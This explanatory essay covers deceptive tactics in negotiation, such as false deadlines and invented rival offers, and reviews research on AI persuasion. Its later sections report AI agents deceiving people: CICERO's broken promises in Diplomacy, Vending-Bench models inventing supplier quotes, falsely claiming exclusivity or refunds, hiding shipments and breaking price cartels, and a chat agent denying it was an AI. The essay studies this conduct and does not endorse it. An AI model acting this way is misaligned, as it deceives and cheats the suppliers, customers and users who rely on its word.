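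*A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, by Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, found that people were more likely to buy when high demand had caused the shortage than when the seller had restricted supply. It found no such advantage for limited-time or limited-quantity offers.

Scarcity tactics can also lead people to look elsewhere. In the first of four experiments in *Beyond the Shelf*, time limits and messages about other shoppers made people more inclined to look for the same product at another online shop. If a buyer falsely tells a supplier that a rival is about to replace her, she might likewise start calling other customers, and an offer from one of them would improve her outside option.

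### Deadlines in bargaining

Unlike most shoppers, negotiators can respond to a deadline by changing their terms. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that high time pressure led to more concessions and more agreements. The effect on negotiators' behaviour was stronger close to the deadline and in simple negotiations, and weaker when the other side was tough and inflexible. A buyer who sets a deadline but refuses to give way on anything else may therefore gain less from it.

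Time pressure may also make a false promise easier to believe. De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, argues that time pressure makes people less willing to think systematically and more likely to rely on unfounded assumptions about the other side's intentions. He includes pressure that negotiators put on themselves, so a false deadline could have this effect if the target believes it. The supplier's decision depends on judging an intention, which De Dreu expects rushed people to do badly. But his theory is about how people process information, and his studies did not test false promises.

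Deadlines may affect people differently when they bargain for others. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes a laboratory game in which time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves. The effect depended on whether they had to answer to others, so a sales manager who must justify a discount to her firm may not respond to a deadline as an owner would.

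A quickly expiring offer also limits the target's search for alternatives. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes mathematical models in which two possible partners keep looking for better deals. A long deadline helps the party making the offer in one way, because a recipient with a good offer in hand becomes choosier about other proposals. But it also gives the recipient more time to find a better offer, and in the models this disadvantage outweighs the benefit. The models explain why the party making an offer would want a short deadline, but they don't show how often people believe a false one.

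Negotiators tend to hide their own deadlines for fear of looking weak. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argued that this is a mistake. According to Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases*, even experienced negotiators in Moore's research expected revealing a deadline to hurt them. But a final deadline ends the talks for both sides, so a counterpart who knows about it has less to gain from stalling and tends to concede sooner.

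*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes a later experiment in which negotiators gained by revealing their deadlines, regardless of whether their outside options were strong or weak. This evidence warrants caution because Moore told Many Co-Authors that Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked, collected and analysed the data for the 2008 study the two of them published on this question.

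Some practitioners give the opposite advice. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a company whose staff told a vendor about their internal deadline for closing a deal. The vendor dragged out the talks, knowing that the staff had promised their superiors a signature by that date. The two views are compatible because this deadline pressured only the company. It could have kept negotiating after the date passed, so the vendor risked little by waiting.

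A buyer who invents a final deadline also puts pressure on himself if the supplier believes it. If he tells her that he will lose a $4,000 discount at five o'clock, she can hold out for better terms until a few minutes before.

Even an arbitrary deadline can be real if the person who sets it is committed to it. During the 1998–99 labour dispute, NBA team owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the players agreed to a contract by 7 January. The date was largely arbitrary, but the Program on Negotiation notes that the owners had publicly committed themselves to it. The two sides settled on 6 January on terms that strongly favoured the owners. Both had lost hundreds of millions of dollars by then, so the deadline was probably not the only reason they settled.

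### Invented rival offers

A rival offer is usually harder to check than a deadline. A supplier can see whether a buyer is still willing to talk after his deadline passes, but he can refuse to show her a rival's offer by calling it confidential. He can also palter, which means misleading her with true statements. For example, he may say that three other suppliers have approached him but leave out that they all wanted more money than she does.

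According to the cheap-talk argument, a supplier should learn nothing from a buyer's claim to have a rival offer unless the buyer could lose something by lying. He could lose the deal if she tells him to take the other offer. Suppose she has already agreed to a $4,000 discount, and he invents a rival offer to get another $1,000. If he loses the whole discount when she calls his bluff, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 0.20. But if he can come back an hour later and say that the rival has dropped out, he loses very little, so she has little reason to believe him.

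His return does give her a reason to doubt his other statements. In the repeated bargaining game that Croson, Boles and Murnighan studied, players could mislead each other about their resources and alternatives, and some later learned the truth. Those players rejected offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from honest players. A buyer who only wants a lower price might accept that risk, but one who also needs the supplier to believe his promise of spring orders has more to lose, because an exposed bluff may make her doubt that promise.

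A negotiator who lies about a rival offer may also have to pay damages. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for allegedly inventing another tenant's offer to make him accept a higher rent.

### Countdown timers and low-stock messages

Nobody knows how often negotiators invent deadlines, but researchers have measured how often online shops do. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) describes a program that visited about 11,000 shopping websites and found 393 countdown timers on 361 of them. The program then returned every four hours for five days. The researchers called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after time ran out. By this test, 157 of the timers (40%) were deceptive. On the fashion site JustFab, for example, an offer was still available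 after its 60-minute timer had expired.

These timers appeared on 140 sites, just over 1% of those the program visited. The true number could be higher, because five days is too short to see a longer timer expire. The program also found 632 messages about low stock, but these are harder to check because a visitor can't count what is in the warehouse. The study doesn't show how many shoppers believed the timers or bought something because of them.

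A shop may extend a sale because it has gone badly, so an offer that continues past its deadline is not always a planned lie. Two Australian cases give more evidence of intent. Rijo (2026) reports in *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400 over sales* that Australia's consumer regulator penalised the two retailers for sales that continued past their advertised end dates. James Lane had planned its extension in advance. Vuly's timer restarted twice, and its discount rose from "up to 30%" to "up to 45%", so some customers who hurried to beat the first deadline may have paid more than those who waited.

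In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace its main rules on unfair selling to consumers. The Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026) reports that the law would ban false messages such as "only 5 left" and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal. Because the law covers sales to consumers, it would not help a supplier whose corporate buyer invents a deadline.

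### Telling a real deadline from a false one

The simplest way to test a deadline is to ask for more time. Abramson, in *Time-Pressured Negotiations*, writes that the most common false deadline is one that can be extended, and advises a negotiator who needs longer to explain why the delay would help the other side too. A delay often helps a sincere buyer, because if the supplier can confirm that he means to place the orders, she will accept an offer she would otherwise refuse. A lying buyer gains nothing from her check and may lose the discount.

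His answer is therefore evidence about the promise as well as the deadline. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of sincere buyers would grant two more days, while the rest have deadlines they can't move, and that only 20% of insincere buyers would agree. If the supplier starts with a 45% chance that this buyer is sincere, his agreement raises it to 77% and his refusal lowers it to 17%. A clever deceiver could spoil the test by granting two days when he knows the check will take a week. Before she asks for time, she should decide what she needs to find out.

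She can also ask who set the deadline and what will happen when it passes. A court date or the closing date of a public tender is easy to confirm. A deadline that exists only because the buyer announced it deserves more suspicion, especially if he can't explain why a two-day delay would matter for orders that are months away. She could test the deadline by letting it pass, but she might lose a good deal. If she puts the chance of receiving the orders at 0.70, accepting is worth $3,000 to her, while missing a real deadline would leave her with the $2,000 from her other customer.

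For the same reason, she would be unwise to ignore every claim of scarcity. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* describes a couple selling a home to a buyer who would get worse mortgage terms after a certain date. Because the sellers knew the date, they could see that a delay might lead the buyer to look for something cheaper, and they would lose someone who loved their home. A real rival bid is also informative because it shows that another supplier thinks the buyer's business is worth having, though that supplier may have believed the same promise about the spring orders.

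## How persuasive AI systems are, and what their persuasion rests on

A buyer who wants to convince a supplier that his spring orders will come can now leave the talking to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model could use Cialdini's cues by flattering the supplier or citing a deadline. It could also answer each of her doubts within seconds with a page of figures, which few human negotiators can do.

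Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people change an opinion. A few measure whether people trust the AI or give something up. Persuasion can produce one of these outcomes without the others. A supplier might agree that the buyer's market is growing and enjoy chatting with the buyer's AI system but still refuse the discount. Accepting a false promise resembles only giving something up, because the supplier has to put $4,000 at risk.

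### Facts and psychological tactics

The largest study of how AI changes opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could.

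An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Two well-known psychological strategies did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

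None of these strategies is one of Cialdini's principles, though deep canvassing has something in common with the liking principle. The results therefore count against psychological tactics in general more than against his list.

In this research, a "fact" is any checkable statement, true or false. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 such claims accurate. Accuracy fell when the models argued most persuasively. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

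The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI's lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 over members of the public. The researchers caution that experienced negotiators and salespeople, whom they did not test, might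 do better.

Coaching helped the debaters only a little. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

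Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from volume, but it does not show why volume persuades. Slowing the AI down changed its speed and the length of its messages as well as the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be a mental shortcut similar to Cialdini's principle of authority. The mock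 jurors who deferred to an expert they could barely follow may have been doing something similar.

A supplier could receive 37 accurate claims about the buyer's market and still learn nothing about whether the buyer intends to order. But the claims might make the orders seem plausible enough to raise her estimate of their likelihood above her threshold.

The effect on opinions fades. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a supplier, who may sign the contract on the day of the conversation.

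### Arguing for false answers

An opinion about policy is seldom simply right or wrong, so we can learn little from these experiments about how well AI can make people believe something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

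| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over humans was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, while those Claude tried to mislead got 45% of the questions it misled them on wrong. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers, where 34.7% followed the model and 28.2% followed people. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable.

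Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it towards wrong answers. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident of the right one, people followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A lie that the target can recognise therefore seems to damage an AI's credibility, but a supplier may not be able to catch a false promise until spring.

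Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded partly by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the humans did. Such confidence would work much like claimed expertise. But the evidence is weak, because DeepSeek used these words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. In the contest with the debaters, AI used fewer of them than people did and still won. The tasks also differed, and a confident tone may help more with a trivia question than with an argument about immigration, but neither study tested this.

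### Cialdini's principles in messages between AI agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines Cialdini's principles directly, but the targets were AI agents, not people. The researchers ran 4,400 simulations of social networks, each with 18 to 42 members played by language models. One agent, or two with opposing aims, tried to change the others' views on a policy over ten rounds. Another model then decided which of Cialdini's six original principles appeared in each persuader's private plan and posts. Human reviewers judged 87.3% of its decisions correct.

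Only 72.7% of the principles in the plans also appeared in the posts. The gap was widest for social proof, which appeared in 85% of plans and 50% of posts. An AI system's plan is therefore an imperfect guide to the tactics in the text its target reads. The two GPT models tested relied most on commitment and social proof in their posts and seldom used reciprocity or scarcity.

Using a principle was not consistently associated with success. For the GPT models, liking was associated with success by a margin of 10 to 13 percentage points when there was one persuader, but with failure by 3 to 7 points when there were two. For GPT-4o, authority was associated with failure by 19 points when the model had no rival, but the association disappeared when it had one.

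These figures do not show that liking helped or that authority hurt. The persuaders chose their tactics to suit the topic, citing authority in 81% of posts on technology policy and 7% of those on cultural norms. If the other agents were harder to persuade on some topics than on others, that alone could produce such associations. The study also has no human data to compare its results with.

### Trust after a week of chat

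Liking has a more obvious role when an AI system has days to build a relationship. In a romance-baiting scam, a swindler befriends someone online, often as a possible romantic partner, and later persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them human trafficking victims forced to take part.

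The scammers' methods resemble several that a dishonest buyer might use. They send frequent, attentive messages and present themselves as successful investors. Once the target has put in some money, they often let her make small, real withdrawals, which work like the small promises a deceiver keeps. They then press her to invest a larger sum quickly. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate or draft messages. Senior staff still handled the final stage because they considered it too important to leave to a machine.

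Gressel and colleagues tested how well AI could build the trust these scams depend on. They asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with each of two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day. After a week, the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent, which added typing errors and delays to its messages and was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI.

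The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

Volunteers described the AI as a good listener who made them feel understood, which fits Cialdini's account of liking. One volunteer grew suspicious because the answers were so caring, and asked the chat partner whether he was using AI to reply. The AI said it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. The volunteer's own account suggests that affection made this false answer easier to believe.

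The comparison has several weaknesses besides its small size. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the tool itself. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers also sent most of their messages to the AI, so it may have benefited from being more available as well as more likeable. Most importantly, the volunteers gave up almost nothing by installing a free app.

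### Getting people to act at a cost

AI models can persuade people to act, which changing their minds does not guarantee. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the first experiment, people who had this conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, and they gave about eight pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In a second experiment, the difference in signing was 19.7 points.

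The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views but the least effective way to get them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. A strategy called commitment escalation raised it by 20.6 points. It led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, much as Freedman and Fraser had followed a small request with a larger one. The most effective instruction let the model choose among all the strategies and raised signing by 23.7 points.

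So Cialdini's consistency principle may matter more for action than for opinion, but the evidence for this is modest. Even the weakest strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the strongest. The second experiment had no group in which the model tried to persuade without a special strategy, so it cannot show how much the commitment tactic added.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased petition signing. With only 15 groups in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The two effects seemed to involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An AI system might likewise find it easier to hurry a supplier who is already inclined to accept than to win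 over one who doubts the promise.

Facts can also persuade people to give money. In the last experiment of the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The average gift was about 7 pence higher after talking to a canvasser than after a neutral chat, and about 21 pence higher after talking to the AI. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, which is a different kind of fact from evidence that a cause is important. They tested no other strategy, so a warmer or more insistent AI might have raised as much.

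These donors gave real money, but very little, and the charity was genuine. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing a false assurance, because the AI had a hidden goal and the choices involved invented products and organisations. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one option, while others read cards that also favoured one option.

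The researchers gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal, but told the first to use manipulative tactics, including false promises and false urgency, and the second not to deceive. In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The first version changed beliefs more on a few measures, but it did not get significantly more people to commit money on any of the three subjects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior.

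This suggests that an AI system can often influence people without obvious manipulation. The study did not test false promises separately, and the AI used them less often than fear, guilt and attacks on other groups, so the results do not show that false promises fail.

Whether AI could persuade people to give, spend or stake money depended on the subject. In the policy task, participants could give some of a bonus of about $3 to a non-profit that did not exist, and talking to the AI made them no more likely to do so than reading the cards. The AI did not increase spending on supplements either. But in the investment task, both versions of the AI made people more likely to stake an extra bonus of about $1 on the strategy they had just chosen.

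Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the supplier's decision, since participants risked their own money after hearing from an adviser with a hidden aim. But Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI with cards, not with a human adviser, and suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people engage with the details. Participants also could not check the funds, which were fictitious, whereas a supplier can ask for a signed order before giving a discount.

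## AI agents that give false assurances when they bargain

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what the AI should argue for, and in one experiment they told it to manipulate people. An AI agent, a system that acts over many steps towards a goal, often gets less guidance. A company might tell an agent to buy stock as cheaply as possible and let it decide what to say to suppliers. Some agents in that position have lied, even though they had no rule that required it, as the fruit-sharing program did.

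### CICERO's broken promises

The best-known early case comes from Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules don't enforce agreements, so players are free to break their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes CICERO, an AI system built by Meta researchers that played 40 online games against 82 people. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

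CICERO planned its moves and wrote its messages in separate steps. It used the board and the conversation to predict what each player was likely to do. A planning algorithm then chose CICERO's own moves and the moves it would propose to the other player. A language model wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or would have hurt CICERO's position. The researchers had trained the language model on a "truthful" part of their data, and they described the finished system as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

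This design tied each message to CICERO's plan at the time of writing. When the board or the conversation changed, CICERO made a new plan, and its earlier promises did not restrict it. The researchers acknowledged that it treated conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message would affect its relationships later in the game. It could therefore promise support that it planned to give, then attack a turn later. Such a promise was not false when CICERO made it, even though CICERO later broke it, like that of the buyer who loses her own customers.

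Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception* (2024) that CICERO had also deceived people deliberately. In one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. In another game it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and later said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player, "I am on the phone with my gf."

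The message to England is the strongest of these examples because the plan with Germany came before the assurance, but the conversation does not show which moves the planning algorithm had selected when the language model wrote to England. The attack on Russia could have been a change of plan. CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend was false, but it gained CICERO nothing in the negotiation except perhaps the appearance of being human.

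CICERO's broken promises do not seem to explain why it won. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. The researchers concluded that it relied more on strategy than on communication.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

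Newer agents write far better than CICERO did. Much of the evidence on how they bargain comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

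Suppliers can cheat the agent, for example by agreeing to terms and then switching to worse ones, and even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. Suppliers also go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent is scored only on its final bank balance.

Andon Labs designed the original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) to test whether an agent could stay coherent over a long task, not to study lying. The agents often failed. Every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into what Petersson called "meltdown" loops. As models got better at running the business, Andon Labs began to report how they treated suppliers.

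Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices. The written reasoning also gives researchers a record of the calculation behind an offer, which they seldom have with human negotiators.

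### False loyalty and invented quotes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model soon set a Vending-Bench record of $8,018. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' report, the model falsely told a supplier that it bought "exclusively from you" and got a price cut of about 40%. It also invented competing quotes for potato chips. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not.

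The claim of exclusivity, like the buyer's promise of spring orders, leads a supplier who believes it to expect more purchases, even though it describes only present ones. The supplier may also feel that such a loyal customer deserves a discount. The refund lie is simpler, since a customer who thinks her money is on its way stops asking for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reported an overall rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developer did not intend, about as low as its predecessor's. A model can behave well across a broad set of tests and still lie in a particular kind of negotiation.

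Models kept inventing price quotes. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, made up a lower offer from a competitor. Andon Labs thinks models rationalize such conduct in their reasoning. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July while fabricating supplier bids.

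All three newer models in the September report, Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 produced the most elaborate example on day 200 of one run, when it needed a new distributor. It estimated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product, and decided to offer about 0.95 times. It then multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79, the ratio of 0.95 to 1.2, and told the new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices "for months", although that relationship had lasted about three weeks.

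A can of Coca-Cola on this list cost $0.95, which implies that the agent had really paid about $1.20. Opus 5.5 could have offered $0.95 openly, but it presented its offer as a past price, which made it look as if another firm had already found it acceptable. It also said the distributor had closed, so the new supplier could not easily have called to check.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could match $2.45, then two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. GPT-6 Sol falsely told a supplier that its current supplier had quoted $23.99, the first time Andon Labs had seen a GPT model lie to a supplier.

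The table lists the main cases and a broken truce between competing agents. The principles assigned to the statements are an interpretation. Andon Labs did not classify the statements this way, and the tests do not show that these cues caused the results. A dash means the statement's effect is unclear.

| Model | Report (2026) | False statement | Closest principle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
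| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | It buys only from this supplier | Reciprocity: loyalty deserves a reward | Price cut of about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | A competitor has offered a lower price | Scarcity: the sale may go to a rival | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Other suppliers have made bids | Scarcity | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | It will not sell below $2.15 | Consistency: an agreement binds those who make it | Rivals agreed, and it undercut them by a cent |
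| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Its last distributor charged about 21% less than it did | Social proof, which is outside the five | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | It pays $1.00 for a soda | Scarcity | New supplier matched the price |
| Grok 4.7 | September | Another wholesaler charges $2.45 | Scarcity | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | Its current supplier quoted $23.99 | Scarcity | – |

Most of these lies are about a rival's price. The model only has to make up a number, and if a supplier challenges the lie, the model loses little because it can search the internet for another wholesaler.

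The supplier that matched the false quote was part of the simulation, so its answer is weak evidence of how a human wholesaler would react. It might also have agreed to $1.00 if Opus 5.5 had simply asked.

Andon Labs also found other kinds of deception. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, a lie of omission that it planned to repeat. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and sold stock that it had promised to pull from sale. The broken promise about stock is the closest to the false promise of spring orders, but it was a false promise only if GPT-6 Sol did not intend to keep it when making it.

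### Truces between competing agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a July 2026 round between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

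GPT-5.6 Sol and two other AI agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

An example with invented sales figures shows how an agent can profit by breaking its promise and cutting its price by one cent. Suppose 90 people buy a bottle each day, and the three machines share them equally at $2.15. Each agent sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and makes $19.50. If one agent charges $2.14 and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, it sells all 90 bottles at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $57.60. If only half of its rivals' customers switch, it still makes $38.40.

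The undercutting was so profitable because GPT-5.6 Sol's promise had kept its rivals' prices high. Without the agreement, they might have been charging $1.80, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to go below that to win their customers. It cut its price immediately, which suggests that it never meant to keep the agreement. Its intent would be more ambiguous if it had cut the price after two weeks of poor sales.

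*AI Models Exhibit Ruthless Behavior in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), a brief news summary from Performance Golf, reports 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These are counts rather than rates, and an agent that makes many truces has more chances to break one. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

Opus 5 could break that many truces only because its rivals kept agreeing to them. Schweitzer and colleagues found that people can be just as forgiving, at least for a while.

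Opus 5 did not win the July round despite its extra betrayals. It finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and well ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The broken promises also have some benefit for customers, because an agent that breaks an agreement to keep prices up lowers the price of a drink. Such agreements between competitors cheat customers and are generally illegal for human firms.

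In September, by contrast, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. Its refusal to collude therefore did not reliably predict honesty in its other dealings.

### High scores without lies

The September comparison suggests that models don't need to lie to bargain well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, averaged about $1,100 less. Opus 5.5 lied more carefully than Sol but averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5 had made.

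The results for an earlier pair of models are more mixed. According to Blockchain News, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena in the spring of 2026 without misleading suppliers, and Andon Labs confirms that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. But when each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. The model also earned less, and by September it was missing from the top ten, where the lowest balance was $7,343. Its honesty could explain the lower earnings, but so could a general loss of ability, since it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning in which there are no suppliers to deceive.

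None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lying, because the models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would run the same model repeatedly with and without an instruction to tell the truth. A November 2026 study comes closer to a direct comparison. When AI agents negotiated with one another over scheduling, lying won an agent its preferred slot more often than persuasion did, and fewer of the talks broke off.

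A false statement can win a negotiation without deciding how well a business does over a year. Andon Labs found that its best performers worked steadily throughout the year and got good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent can do all of this honestly, and there is much room to improve by honest means. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

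### An instruction to maximise money

The agents lied under Vending-Bench instructions that each model would be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The instructions in some earlier runs reportedly also told the model to do whatever it took. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's testing, the arena instructions for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, threatened to shut down agents that made too little money.

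Such instructions make a model more likely to deceive than it would be in an ordinary conversation, but they contain no request to deceive, and GPT-6 Astra ran the same benchmark without lying. This weakens the objection that the model is only playing a game, and that a false quote in Vending-Bench is no worse than a false promise in Diplomacy. Companies also set profit targets for the people and software that do their buying. A firm that would fire a purchasing manager for inventing quotes may forget to tell its AI agent not to invent them.

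The simulation also removes some of the reasons a real buyer has to be honest. The agent has no career to protect and no conscience anyone can rely on, and the year has a fixed end. In Sobel's model of credibility, a deceiver stops protecting his reputation as the last round approaches. The quoted lies don't fit that pattern especially well, since Opus 5.5 invented the soda quote on day 6. It had plenty of other suppliers to write to, so it may have had little reputation to protect at any point.

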